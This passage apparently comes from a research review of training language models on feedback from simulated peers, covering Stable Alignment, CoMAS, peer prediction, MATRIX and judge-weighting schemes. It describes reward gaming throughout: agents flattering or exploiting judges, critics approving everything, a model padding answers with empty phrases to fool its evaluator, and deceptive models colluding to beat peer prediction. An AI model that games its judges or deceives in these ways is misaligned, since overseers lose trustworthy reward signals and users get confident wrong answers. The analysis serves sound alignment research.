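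The paper's sample answers give some idea of what engagement looks like. Stable Alignment refuses three versions of a request for help with a bank robbery and ends each refusal by thanking the user. ChatGPT also refuses all three but thanks the user only once. Three answers are too few to establish a pattern, but a model that had learned to keep a polite panel interested might well write like this.

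This is gaming only if the extra engagement came at the expense of quality. People may really like talking to the model, in which case the peers rewarded the right thing. The participants didn't find it less honest or helpful than ChatGPT. But they could only mark down faults they noticed, and a pleasant tone can make a false statement harder to notice.

### Fixed ratings can still mislead

Defenders of Stable Alignment have two good replies. First, scores on TruthfulQA rose, which a preference for pleasant answers would not explain. Second, the judges had finished rating before LLaMA's training began, so LLaMA could not get their feedback on new answers.

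The TruthfulQA result is good evidence that the training data contained information about truth. This isn't surprising, because raters are told to look for false information when they answer the alignment question, and some of the agents ran on GPT-4, which had far more knowledge than LLaMA. But a good reward model would also raise the score, so the result doesn't show that the ratings work differently from a reward. It shows that following the ratings, comments and revisions helped LLaMA more than it hurt on this test.

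Training on a fixed record, which researchers call offline training, removes one way of gaming the judges, but its history suggests that the protection is limited.

DPO, which appeared in 2023, seemed to offer a way around the decline in quality that Gao and colleagues had measured, because it trains no separate reward model. Yet the paper that introduced it has the subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The reason lies in the usual objective, which is to earn as much reward as possible while paying a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best model for this objective gives each answer y a probability

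π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the original probability, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Rearranging the formula gives

R(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + c

where c is the same for every answer to a given question. The change in a model's probabilities therefore implies a reward. With β at 0.1, a model that has become four times as likely to give one answer, and no more likely to give another, behaves as if the first were worth about 0.14 more. DPO adjusts the model until its implied rewards fit the comparisons.

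The penalty in Stable Alignment can be read in a similar way, although it doesn't use the original model. If we treat −J as the score LLaMA implicitly gives an answer, training pushes the best answer to outscore each of the others by at least M times the gap in ratings. LLaMA's own probabilities therefore have to reproduce the judges' ranking, so LLaMA itself takes the place of a separate reward model.

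In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such methods avoid the decline in quality. They studied DPO and two related methods and found a pattern much like the one Gao and colleagues had seen. Models that moved far from their starting point got worse, and the decline often began before the first pass through the data was complete. Liu and colleagues trained for two passes, and the README's command runs seven. The 2024 experiments didn't involve a simulated society or the loss that Stable Alignment uses, so they can't establish that LLaMA declined, but they show that training without a live judge is not enough to prevent a decline.

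In the game-show example, one way this can happen is if J rises from 2.0 to 2.1 for the pleasing answer and from 1.8 to 2.5 for the blunt one. The model is then less likely to give either answer, so it must be more likely to write something else, which no judge has rated. But the gap between the two answers now exceeds the required margin of 0.3, so the penalty falls from 0.5 to zero. If the loss consisted only of this penalty, it would be at its minimum.

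Stable Alignment has a safeguard here, because its loss also includes J_best. With λ at 0.2, the total loss is 2.10 before and after the change, so training would not favour it. With λ at 2, the total would fall from 3.0 to 2.1, and training would favour the change. This may explain why Liu and colleagues found that too large a λ lowered LLaMA's alignment ratings and made its text less fluent. Those ratings followed a procedure that uses a language model as the judge, so they should have risen if LLaMA had learned to exploit such judges. Their decline looks more like the result of damage to the model than of gaming.

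As of 2026, training on the gap between better and worse answers can still widen the gap while making the better answer less likely, which is a known limitation of the approach. This applies to losses like SimPO, a 2024 method that resembles Stable Alignment's penalty in that it averages over the length of an answer, requires a margin and doesn't use the original model as a reference.

A fixed record therefore makes deliberate-looking exploits unlikely, but LLaMA can still copy any mistake that the judges made consistently, and long training can push it towards text that they never saw. Comparing people's ratings with the observers' during training could distinguish these two problems. The observers' ratings would keep rising while people's ratings fell if LLaMA had learned the judges' mistakes, whereas both would probably fall if it had drifted into bad text.

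### When agents survive by approval

Li and colleagues' method, EvolutionaryAgent, selects agents over several generations without training a model. An agent's descendants depend on a single score, which the observer assigns on a scale from 1 to 7.

The observer is usually GPT-3.5-Turbo. One item in its questionnaire for the year 2040 is about how the agent contributes to technology that reinforces democracy. The lowest score, 1, is for agents whose conduct has an unclear connection with the norm. The highest is for agents that greatly benefit society, understand all its norms deeply and promote them. No level describes an agent that opposes the norm on principle, so it would presumably get a 1, the same score as an indifferent agent.

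Li and colleagues told the observer to rely mainly on behaviour, because an agent's statements "may be exaggerated". But behaviour in this society is also text. An agent acts by writing down its next plan, so it can seem to do impressive things by describing impressive plans.

Two answers to the question about democracy suggest what succeeds. A "Quantum Reality Architect" mentions partnerships with local government and schools, and a feedback system that measures the effects of its programmes. It scored 5 and survived. An "Augmented Reality Experience Designer" proposes virtual tours of government buildings and simulations that teach citizens their rights. It scored 3 and the system replaced it. The losing answer repeats a phrase from the norm word for word, so copying the norm's wording wasn't enough to win. The winning answer doesn't obviously describe more useful work, though the observer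 also considered the agents' behaviour.

Agents may also adapt to their observer's preferences. In another example, the fittest agent under Claude 2.1 says that it has begun to quantify its impact and set measurable targets. Claude 2.1 praises the targets and asks for more data. The other observers' comments on their fittest agents put less weight on measurement. Agents use such comments to improve, so they could pick up an observer's preferences from them, although one example per observer can't show that they did.

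Li and colleagues found that the range of scores varied considerably with the observer model, so an agent's fitness depends partly on which model judges it. GPT-4 was the strictest observer and came closest to human scores. Larger populations also achieved higher fitness. Li and colleagues attribute this to diversity, because a larger group is more likely to include an agent that suits the society at that time. But picking the best-rated agents from a larger group also optimises harder against the observer, much like sampling more answers and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest.

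Some evidence counts against gaming. As the agents' alignment scores rose, their scores on three sets of ordinary tasks, with 50 samples from each, also rose, so selection for approval did not seem to make them less capable. However, a language model also scored these tasks, and it could share the observer's preferences.

The norms that Li and colleagues set in advance are all benign. They call for good education, international cooperation, sustainability, fair distribution, strong democratic institutions and the ethical use of technology. An agent that wants approval and one that wants to do good will often behave alike under such norms, so one has to imagine a bad norm to see which of them the method selects.

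In one experiment, Li and colleagues kept ten agents and replaced half of them at each step. Suppose the norm in such a population is "Report neighbours who criticise the government," and four of the ten agents refuse to inform. Those four will probably receive the lowest scores and be replaced by the informers' offspring at the first selection. Mutation may produce another agent that refuses, but the observer will judge it by the same norm. If the next norm is based on how the top scorers behave, informers will be the ones who shape it.

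Two things could slow this down. Li and colleagues chose a direction for the norms that leads to a society with democratic rights, and the scoring scale mentions social progress, so an observer might decide that informing on neighbours is not progress and mark it down. But that judgment would have to come from the observer's own values. In a model such as GPT-4, those values come in good part from training with human feedback and a reward model, which peer methods are supposed to replace.

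Stable Alignment raises a milder form of the same worry. It asks about "shared social values" without defining them, so the judges must rely on their own idea of what people value. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simulations with publicly available models may mainly reflect mainstream judgments. Adding similar judges would not help where the mainstream is wrong, as it is about the game-show puzzle.

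Li and colleagues recognise the danger in their method. They don't assume that social norms are free of bias, discrimination or oppression, and they say norms may evolve in unethical directions. They propose that regulators check the norms periodically and intervene when necessary. These regulators would judge the norms from outside the society, by standards that don't depend on which agents survived.

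## The case that the outcome depends on the rules of the peer game

Li and colleagues would have regulators outside the society correct bad norms, while Xue and colleagues tried to build a correction into the society itself. In their system, CoMAS, a critic that approves of everything earns nothing. They also trained versions with a rule missing, so their experiments can test whether the rules matter when the models and problems stay the same. If the rules do matter, neither of the other two views is right in general.

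### Opposed rewards

CoMAS trains agents on 2,000 problems in maths, programming and science. In the main experiment, four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with about 3 billion parameters, discuss each problem for eight rounds. In each round, a solver proposes a solution, a critic looks for mistakes in it, and a scorer rates how serious they are. The system picks an agent at random for each job, so an agent sometimes criticises or scores its own solution. Solvers and critics can read the previous two rounds, but the scorer sees only the problem, the solution and the criticism.

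The scorer chooses a score τ from 1 to 3. The solver's reward is (τ − 1)/2 and the critic's is (3 − τ)/2.

| Score τ | Meaning | Solver's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The solution is correct and the criticism fails | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The solution has minor flaws but is mostly correct | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | The criticism identifies a fatal mistake | 0 | 1 |

The solver's and critic's rewards always add up to 1, so whatever the critic gains, the solver loses. A scorer gets 0 for any score in the required format and −1 for one the system can't read. Xue and colleagues wanted scorers to be neutral, and scorers have no stake in the argument, but they also gain nothing by being right.

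Training then makes an output more likely if it earned more than the average in its batch, and less likely if it earned less. An agent uses the same weights for all three jobs, so what it learns as a solver or critic can also change how it scores. The training formula includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Xue and colleagues set its weight to zero, so nothing in the reward discourages a large drift.

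### Three answers about a copper wire

One discussion in the paper's appendix shows how the rewards work. The problem is to find the length of a copper wire that weighs 22 g and is 0.25 mm thick, given that copper has a density of 8.96 g/cm³. The volume is about 2.455 cm³ and the cross-section is about 0.000491 cm², so the wire is about 5,000 cm long.

A solver answers 49.14 cm because it takes the radius to be 0.125 cm instead of 0.0125 cm. The critic spots this mistake but also raises three wrong objections, then arrives at 49.14 cm itself. The scorer gives a 1, but attributes the error to a wrong value of π. The solver gets 0 and the critic gets 1, which is fair even though the scorer's reason is wrong.

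In the next round, the solver answers 5,000 cm, which is right despite a slip in the working. The critic complains about details but agrees with the answer. The scorer gives a 2, so the solver and the critic get 0.5 each.

The answer after that is 4,840 cm, about 3 percent too short, because the solver miscalculated the cross-section. The critic writes down the correct cross-section, which reveals the mistake, but then multiplies where it should divide and concludes that the wire is 2.38 cm long. The scorer dismisses the whole criticism, calls the solution completely correct and gives it a 3. The solver gets 1 and the critic gets nothing.

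So the wrong answer earned twice as much as the right one. The scorer judges a solution together with an attack on it, so a poor attack helps the solution. This should partly average out over many discussions, because right answers are usually easier to defend. But a solver can also raise its reward by writing solutions that are hard to attack, and a critic can raise its own by writing objections that only sound fatal. In the game-show puzzle, a critic could object that the chances must be equal because two doors remain, and any scorer with the same misconception would give it full marks.

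### Mutual approval without a scorer

In one variant, Xue and colleagues removed the scorer and let the critics vote on whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of critics who supported its solution, and the critics were rewarded for agreeing with one another. Average rewards started at about 0.8 and climbed towards 1.0, because the agents came to endorse every solution.

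Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of critics vote "correct" regardless of the solution. Critics are rewarded for matching a randomly chosen colleague, whether or not the solution is right, so a critic who votes "correct" will match 80 percent of the time, while one who votes "incorrect" will match only 20 percent of the time. Training therefore makes approval more common, which further increases the reward for approving. The critics would agree just as well if they all rejected everything, but solvers would then get no reward, and these agents were inclined to approve from the start.

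In the paper's example of this result, the solver must find the voltage across a copper strip carrying 34 A in a magnetic field of 0.95 T. The correct answer is about 16 microvolts. The solver's algebra cancels almost everything except the field, leaving an answer of 0.95 V, which is about 60,000 times too large. One critic checks the steps and judges them correct. The other first says there is a calculation error, then repeats the same calculation, gets 0.95 V and also votes "correct". All three outputs earn the maximum reward.

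Training produced this mutual approval, which also meets the definition of peer-approval gaming because approval rose while performance did not. But the damage was small. The table gives averages over seven tests of maths, coding, science and general knowledge, calculated from the paper's detailed results. In the "Consistency" column, the model answers each question several times and its most common answer counts.

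| Model | Single answer | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| CoMAS, four agents | 55.7 | 58.9 |
| CoMAS, two agents | 54.5 | 57.8 |
| Without a scorer | 54.1 | 56.6 |
| Without a critic | 53.4 | 56.2 |

Without a scorer, the trained model performed slightly worse than the untrained one, by less than 0.1 points for single answers and about 0.3 points with Consistency. The training seems to have taught the model almost nothing, because identical rewards give the algorithm nothing to learn from. Mutual approval may therefore be one of the less dangerous forms of gaming, since it wastes the training, whereas a reward that favoured flattery would keep pushing the model towards flattery.

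The comparison also somewhat overstates the full design's advantage. Xue and colleagues say they used two agents in their ablation studies (experiments that remove part of a system), but they compare the two variants' scores with those of the four-agent version. If the variants had two agents, they should be compared with two-agent CoMAS. The advantage over the version without a scorer then shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.4 for single answers, and from 2.3 to 1.1 with Consistency. The rules still make a difference, but a much smaller one than the paper's comparison suggests.

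### Harsher scores without a critic

In the other variant, Xue and colleagues removed the critic, so an agent scored each solution without reading an objection to it. Average rewards again started at about 0.8, but this time they fell as the agents judged more strictly but no better.

In the paper's example, a solver has to find how much hydrogen a chemical reaction produces. It answers 0.323 moles, and the exact figure is about 0.325. The scorer gives the solution a 1 and accuses the solver of using an approximation that appears nowhere in it, and of neglecting the container's volume, which cancels out of the calculation.

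Xue and colleagues call the fall in rewards unexpected and don't identify a cause, but the rules at least allowed it. Scorers get no reward for accuracy, so no reward corrects them when changes to the shared weights make them harsher. A critic also gives the scorer a specific claim to check. Without a critic, the scorer has to find the faults itself, and no other agent objects if it makes them up. Right and wrong solutions then both get a 1, which distinguishes them no better than giving both a 3.

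Performance fell by about 0.8 points for single answers and 0.7 with Consistency. For single answers, the entire drop came from HumanEval, a coding test, where the score fell from 68.9 to 63.4. Gains and losses on the other six tests cancelled out. Approval also fell, so this variant's failure was not peer-approval gaming.

### Does the full design prevent gaming?

Xue and colleagues conclude that their way of forming rewards prevents both training collapse and reward gaming. They cite the agents' average rewards, which stay around 0.5, as evidence of stable training. But the rules guarantee this average, because each solution has one critic and the two rewards add up to 1 whatever the scorer decides. If scorers gave every solution a 3, solvers would average 1, critics would average 0, and the overall average would still be 0.5. Each agent's own average also stays close to 0.5 as long as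 no agent is much better than the others, because the system assigns jobs at random. Readers therefore can't tell from the curve whether the agents are arguing honestly or whether the scorers are reading their arguments. Separate curves for solvers and critics would be more informative.

The opposed rewards give a reason to expect less mutual approval. A critic that endorses a solution usually gets 0, while any objection that persuades the scorer gets a higher reward, so training makes endorsements less likely. But this only sets the critic against the solver, and either can still learn to exploit the scorer.

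The test scores are better evidence than the reward curve, because they don't come from the peers. Four-agent CoMAS improved on the untrained model in all seven tests, by an average of 1.5 points for single answers. MAPoRL, another way of training several agents together, improved by about 1 point in the same comparison, although Xue and colleagues gave it rewards from a program that checked the answers. A version of CoMAS with 7 billion parameters also gained 1.5 points on average and didn't get worse on any test. These gains would be hard to explain if the agents had mainly learned to exploit their scorers.

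The gains are modest, though, and the most impressive one is misleading. When agents solved problems together in a framework called AutoGen, training raised their score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, by 19.8 points, from 52.6 to 72.4. But the untrained model scored 84.0 working alone, so the trained agents still did worse together than a single untrained agent. The 7-billion-parameter model already scored 87.4 in AutoGen before training and gained only 2.6 points.

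Xue and colleagues also checked the rewards against known answers at several points in training. They report that the rewards became more accurate as the agents improved, which they take as evidence against gaming. Between the start and step 30, the proportion of approved solutions that were correct rose from 39.5 to 50.1 percent. But the agents' accuracy on the validation problems also rose, from 38.4 to 45.8 percent, so approved solutions would have been correct more often by the end even if they had been chosen at random. The proportion of correct solutions that were approved rose from 20.3 percent to 38.1 percent at step 10, then fell to 29.0 percent at step 30.

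If all these figures describe the same set of solutions, the agents at step 30 approved about 29 percent of the correct solutions and 24 percent of the wrong ones, so approval was a very weak signal of correctness. It may still have been enough to learn from, because the four-agent run produced 768,000 training samples and a small difference can add up. Approval became rarer after step 10 while accuracy kept rising, which isn't what gaming by solvers would look like. But the growing number of correct solutions that failed to win approval could mean that critics were learning to win arguments they should have lost. That would also be peer-approval gaming, but it would benefit the critics.

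All of this evidence comes from problems with right answers. There, a correct solution has an advantage because a scorer can check an objection by redoing a calculation. It's much less clear what would happen with a question like whether to report a friend who cheats on her taxes. A critic can object to something in any answer, and the scorer can't settle the objection with a calculation. The safest strategy for a solver might be to say as little as possible that a critic could attack.

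### Longer training and harder evidence

CoMAS also trained for only one pass through its 2,000 problems. This short training matters because of an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K without showing it any answers. An evaluator read each solution and was asked whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". In the main version, the evaluator was the model being trained, with its current weights.

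Accuracy at first rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the true answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued the training far beyond this point, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to repeat its final answer many times and to write empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer." Rentschler and Roberts think these phrases exploited the evaluator's tendency to answer yes. Using a panel of four different evaluators did not prevent the collapse, but revealing the true answer to the evaluator on 1 percent of the problems largely did.

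The evaluators here were not peers in a conversation, and they had no critic to help them. The setup is closest to CoMAS without a critic, yet approval went up instead of down. This counts against a simple version of the third view, because it suggests that the rules don't determine the outcome by themselves. The model, the form of the reward and the length of training also matter. The experiment also makes CoMAS's test scores less reassuring, because Rentschler and Roberts would have seen no gaming either if they had stopped when accuracy peaked. A critic might have exposed the empty phrases, but nobody can tell from a short run how CoMAS would behave in a long one.

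Several other systems from 2026 keep part of the reward outside the agents' control, though they are not replications of CoMAS. In *SAGE* (2026), a critic scores questions and plans, but an external check decides whether an answer is correct. *MAS-Loop* (2026) uses opposed rewards much like those in CoMAS. One model designs a team of agents, another tries to repair it, and the designer loses reward when a repair succeeds. Success is measured by running the repaired team on the task again, so neither model can win by persuasion. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) lists "reward hacking through self-praise" among the failures its developers met when a language model acted as judge. They countered it partly by basing some of the reward on a rule-based check.

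Systems in which the judges learn too are harder to assess. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) warns that without an answer key, training pushes a model towards outputs that its scorer overrates, and that a scorer sharing the model's weights changes with it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), by contrast, develops agents and their evaluators together and reports that adversarial objectives corrected faults such as evaluators' preference for their own work. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), the evaluator earns part of its reward by choosing criteria that give consistent results across different reports on the same query. This resembles the agreement rule that led to mutual approval in CoMAS, since a criterion that every report satisfies would presumably give very consistent results.

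### Rewards for informative reports

Long before language models, economists and computer scientists worked on the similar problem of getting human raters to report honestly when nobody could check their reports. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, summarises two of their solutions. Peer prediction scores each rating against the ratings of others so that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no rater can gain by being the only one to deviate. The Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

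For example, suppose the truth serum is used to score 100 judges. Each says whether a game-show contestant gains by switching and predicts how many of the others will say yes. Thirty judges say yes, while the group's average prediction was 10. In its basic form, the score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. The judges who said yes score log(30/10), or about 1.1. The 70 who said that switching makes no difference had a predicted share of 90 percent, so they score log(70/90), or about −0.25. The correct minority scores higher, although it would have lost a simple vote. The method uses the fact that people who know the puzzle also know that most others get it wrong.

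Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the expert, predicts the first model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer. If the expert assigns the first model's answer a probability of P before and P′ after, the second model receives a reward of log P′ − log P. The second model's reward is therefore higher when its answer helps the expert predict what others will write.

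Suppose the expert is predicting an answer that explains that switching wins two times in three, and at first gives it a probability of 10 percent. Reading another correct explanation might raise this to 40 percent, for a score of log 4, or about 1.4. A compliment to the person who asked would leave it at 10 percent and score zero. An argument for equal chances might lower it to 2 percent and score about −1.6. The expert isn't asked to rate how much it likes an answer, so flattery has much less opportunity to raise the score than in Stable Alignment or CoMAS.

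But the score compares an answer with what other models say, so it could favour the misconception if most of them hold it. Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed answer can still do well, because someone who understands a tricky problem can often predict the mistakes that others make. An answer that explains both why switching helps and why most people doubt it would prepare the expert for either response, unlike an answer from someone who has only the misconception. Under certain assumptions, they prove that honest answers are an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected reward. The main one is that all the agents have the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. If their prior beliefs differ, a weaker version holds when the group is large and representative enough.

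They also used the method for training. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, to give deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. A judge with 7 billion parameters that simply rated the answers was less effective. This is the best evidence that a change in the rule can protect training from a weak judge. However, like Stable Alignment, the experiment used a fixed record, so the result may not carry over to live rewards. The method also changed little when applied to a Llama model that nobody had taught to deceive.

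The results also depend on the subject. Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with accuracy in many fields. The correlation was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, meaning that higher scores went with lower accuracy. They suspect that models share fewer prior beliefs outside science and mathematics. If so, peer prediction will be least reliable on the moral and social questions that Stable Alignment was built for.

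Prost notes that both methods assume raters don't collude, which leaves them vulnerable to coordination. Thirty judges could agree to back the same false answer and to predict that hardly anyone will choose it. The truth serum would then reward them as if they knew something the others didn't. Qiu and colleagues tested a related problem with four models, some of which had instructions to deceive. When one of the four was deceptive, it scored worse than the honest ones. When two or three were, the deceptive models scored better. A much smaller expert still favoured honest answers when half the models were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three of the four were. The deceptive models had not made any agreement, but their similar instructions and identical weights were enough to make their answers useful for predicting one another. In a society where all the peers run on one model,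 shared mistakes could have the same effect.

### Consequences instead of approval

CoMAS and peer prediction change the rewards for judges, while Pang's system, MATRIX, changes what is simulated. It simulates what happens to people when somebody acts on an answer, instead of having those simulated people rate the answer.

The model first answers a request in its usual way. It then invents the people and objects that the answer would affect and breaks the answer into steps, which a simulated user carries out one at a time. The other characters respond according to their own interests. A "social modulator", the same model in another role, decides whether each action is possible and which characters would notice it. It also comments on the harm each action might do. At the end, the modulator summarises what happened, and the model uses the summary to criticise and revise its original answer.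 Developers then fine-tune the model on the revised answers and the simulated dialogues, so that it can give better answers without running a simulation.

The request to steal from a cash register shows the difference. In Sandbox, peers would rate the draft. In MATRIX, the simulated user waits for the shift change and takes the money, the manager finds the drawer short, and a colleague who had the next shift loses her job. The model revises its answer with these events in mind. A more charming answer wouldn't save the colleague's job, and training has no score to raise because no character gives one.

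In a survey that collected 875 human ratings, people judged a 13-billion-parameter model trained with MATRIX to be better aligned with human values than GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. Pang also found that alignment improved with more agents and more interactions in the simulation. These results support the method, but they don't measure gaming, because nobody trained a model on the same scenes with ratings added.

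MATRIX relies on the model's understanding of the world instead of a judge's taste. If the model wrongly treats the chances in the game-show puzzle as equal, it may write scenes in which switching doesn't help, because it also determines what is behind the simulated doors. The modulator checks for harm, so it might let a useless but harmless answer pass without comment. The same model writes the story, the criticism and the revision, which leaves no separate judge to flatter but also none to correct its mistakes. Pang says as much when he describes MATRIX as a way to activate the model's existing knowledge of social norms, not to create new knowledge.

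### Where the three views part

The rules clearly affect whether agents end up approving of everything, but changing them doesn't settle the argument, because each rule still depends on the judges. CoMAS relies on the scorer's verdict, peer prediction on the independence of the other answers, and MATRIX on the model's understanding of how people behave.

One of the three questions still in dispute is whether the peers' errors cancel out. If peers make mistakes independently, a case like the copper wire hardly matters, but if they share their mistakes, the comparison with a reward model holds however many peers there are.

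Solvers may learn to win scorers' approval by being right, or by adding confident phrases and leaving out anything a critic could attack. Defenders of peer feedback expect solvers mostly to learn to be right, while sceptics expect more confident phrasing and strategic omission as training goes on.

If the trained model keeps a disposition to please after the peers are gone, its answers will change with its audience.

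## Whether more peers correct one another's errors

Suppose that n peers rate an answer and the reward is their average rating. Each rating differs from the answer's true quality by a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two peers have a correlation of ρ. The average then has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When errors are independent, ρ is 0 and a hundred peers reduce the variance to σ²/100. When ρ is 0.5, they reduce it only to 0.505σ², about what two independent judges would achieve. Adding more peers barely helps, because the variance never falls below ρσ². In general, n peers are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

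Adding more peers doesn't reduce a bias they all share. If a compliment adds a point to every peer's rating, it adds a point to the average, however many peers there are. More peers may even make it easier for a model to learn to give compliments, because averaging removes the noise that would otherwise obscure their effect.

A shared mistake counts as a bias when one looks at a single question and as correlated error when one looks at many. If all the peers believe that the chances in the game-show puzzle are equal, their ratings on that question share a bias. Over a thousand questions, if the peers fail together on some and not on others, their shared mistakes produce a high correlation, ρ. Measured correlations are therefore a rough guide to how often the peers rating a model in training will all be wrong together.

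### When most judges are biased

Ghasemi and Crowley, in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem with what they call a Social MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts and collects rewards. In the social version, the reward comes from several judges, and judge m rates action a in situation s as

r_m = R*(s, a) + b_m(s, a) + ε_m

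Here R* is the true value, which the learner never sees; b_m is the judge's systematic bias; and ε_m is random noise. A truthful judge has a bias near zero. A sycophantic judge favours whatever the learner already tends to do, and an adversarial judge marks down what is really good.

Their Proposition 1 is about regret, the total value a learner loses by not always choosing the best option. Suppose the option with the highest average rating is not the best one, and the two differ in true value by Δ. Then any learner whose regret, as measured by the ratings, grows more slowly than the number of steps T has a true regret of at least

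T·Δ − O(√(T ln T))

The subtracted term grows much more slowly than T, so in the long run the loss is about Δ per step. This is because a learner can do well by the ratings only if it picks the top-rated option almost every time, and each of those picks adds Δ to the loss.

For example, suppose two options have true values of 1.0 and 0.4. Three of ten judges rate truthfully, and the other seven add 1 to the worse option's rating. The worse option's average rating is then 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, which beats the better option's 1.0, and the learner loses 0.6 each time it chooses the worse option. Over a million steps, it loses nearly 600,000. A hundred judges in the same proportions would produce the same average and the same loss.

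The size of the bias matters as much as the number of biased judges. With five biased judges instead of seven, the worse option averages 0.9 and the learner chooses correctly. But a single judge who added 7 would raise the average as much as seven judges who each add 1. Using the median instead of the mean would protect the learner from that one extreme judge, but not from the seven, who would raise the worse option's median to 1.4.

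Proposition 1 assumes that the ratings favour the wrong option, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens among language models. It does show that neither a better learning algorithm nor longer training would fix the problem; a more efficient learner settles on the wrong option sooner.

### Judging the judges

Ghasemi and Crowley propose a remedy called Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA). It compares the judges with a few facts that the learner already knows, which the paper calls axioms, whereas consensus methods compare the judges with one another.

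All judges start with equal weight. On some steps, one in ten in the main experiments, the learner looks up the known value z of what it has just done and changes the weight w_m of each judge:

w_m ← w_m · exp(−η · |y_m − z|)

Here y_m is the judge's rating and η sets how fast trust changes. The learner then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and trains on the weighted average of the ratings.

In the example with ten judges, let η be 0.5 and suppose the learner checks the worse option. The truthful judges are right, while the biased ones are off by 1 and lose 39 percent of their weight before rescaling. Their combined share falls from 70 to 59 percent, which lowers the worse option's weighted rating to 0.99 and puts the better option ahead after a single check. Ten checks would leave the biased judges with about 1.5 percent of the weight. But checking the better option would not change the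 weights, because all ten judges rate it correctly.

None of the experiments used language models. In a grid world of 100 squares, the goal was worth 20 points and lava −50. Eight of ten judges rated a worthless "candy" square at 10 points and lava at only −1. Learners that used the mean or median rating went for the candy, while the ESA learner found the safe route. In a second test, eight of ten judges penalised a simulated one-legged robot for moving. A standard learner stood still, whereas the ESA learner hopped roughly as well as one trained on the true reward.

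In the remaining test, a repeated choice among ten options, ESA again worked when 80 percent of the judges were biased. Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's reliability from its agreement with the others, did best when 20 percent were biased and failed at 60 percent. ESA also failed when every judge was biased. The paper describes the learner as withdrawing trust from everyone in that case, but the rescaled weights always add up to 1, so the rule as written would leave it trusting whichever judge was least wrong.

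The tests made recovery easier than it would be in a simulated society. In the grid world, the learner only checks what the judges say about lava. This exposes the judges who lie about candy because they also lie about lava, and by so much that one check reduces their weight to almost nothing. A judge who was honest about lava but lied about candy would keep its full weight. In the robot test, the check signal is the true reward, according to the paper's list of settings. A learner that sees the true reward on a tenth of its steps could learn from it directly, though more slowly.

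### Known answers to questions of value

Ghasemi and Crowley also prove a result about judges who adapt to avoid detection. They assume that the check is an unbiased estimate of true value with a typical error of σ. A judge can then keep its influence only if its bias is at most 2σ, a level they consider harmless. But if σ is 0.5, the limit is 1, the same bias that reversed the ranking in the example.

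Unbiased checks exist for arithmetic, code and recorded facts, and they often require few resources. Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented their model's collapse by giving its evaluator the true answer to 1 percent of the problems.

Questions of value are harder. Nearly everyone agrees on some answers, such as that one shouldn't help a thief empty a cash register, but most language models would pass that check, so it would do little to separate good judges from bad ones. There is no agreed answer on whether to report a friend who cheats on her taxes. Developers could supply their own, and ESA would then give the most weight to the peers who share the developers' opinion. The developers may want this, but the standard would then come from them instead of the society. The paper names its reliance on fixed, hand-designed axioms as its main limitation.

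Judges that do well on one kind of question may do badly on another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. The three averaged 92 percent accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of such judgments, but 71 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences about safety. A reputation based on RewardBench would have overstated how reliable all three were on PKU-SafeRLHF.

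Developers can check for some biases without knowing the right answer. For example, they could show a peer the same advice about the friend's taxes with and without a compliment. The two ratings should be equal however good the advice is, so ESA could reduce the weight of peers whose ratings differ. This test would detect a bias toward flattery even on a contested question, but not a moral misconception. Developers also have to suspect a bias before they can test for it.

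### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

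A majority vote corrects fewer errors when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

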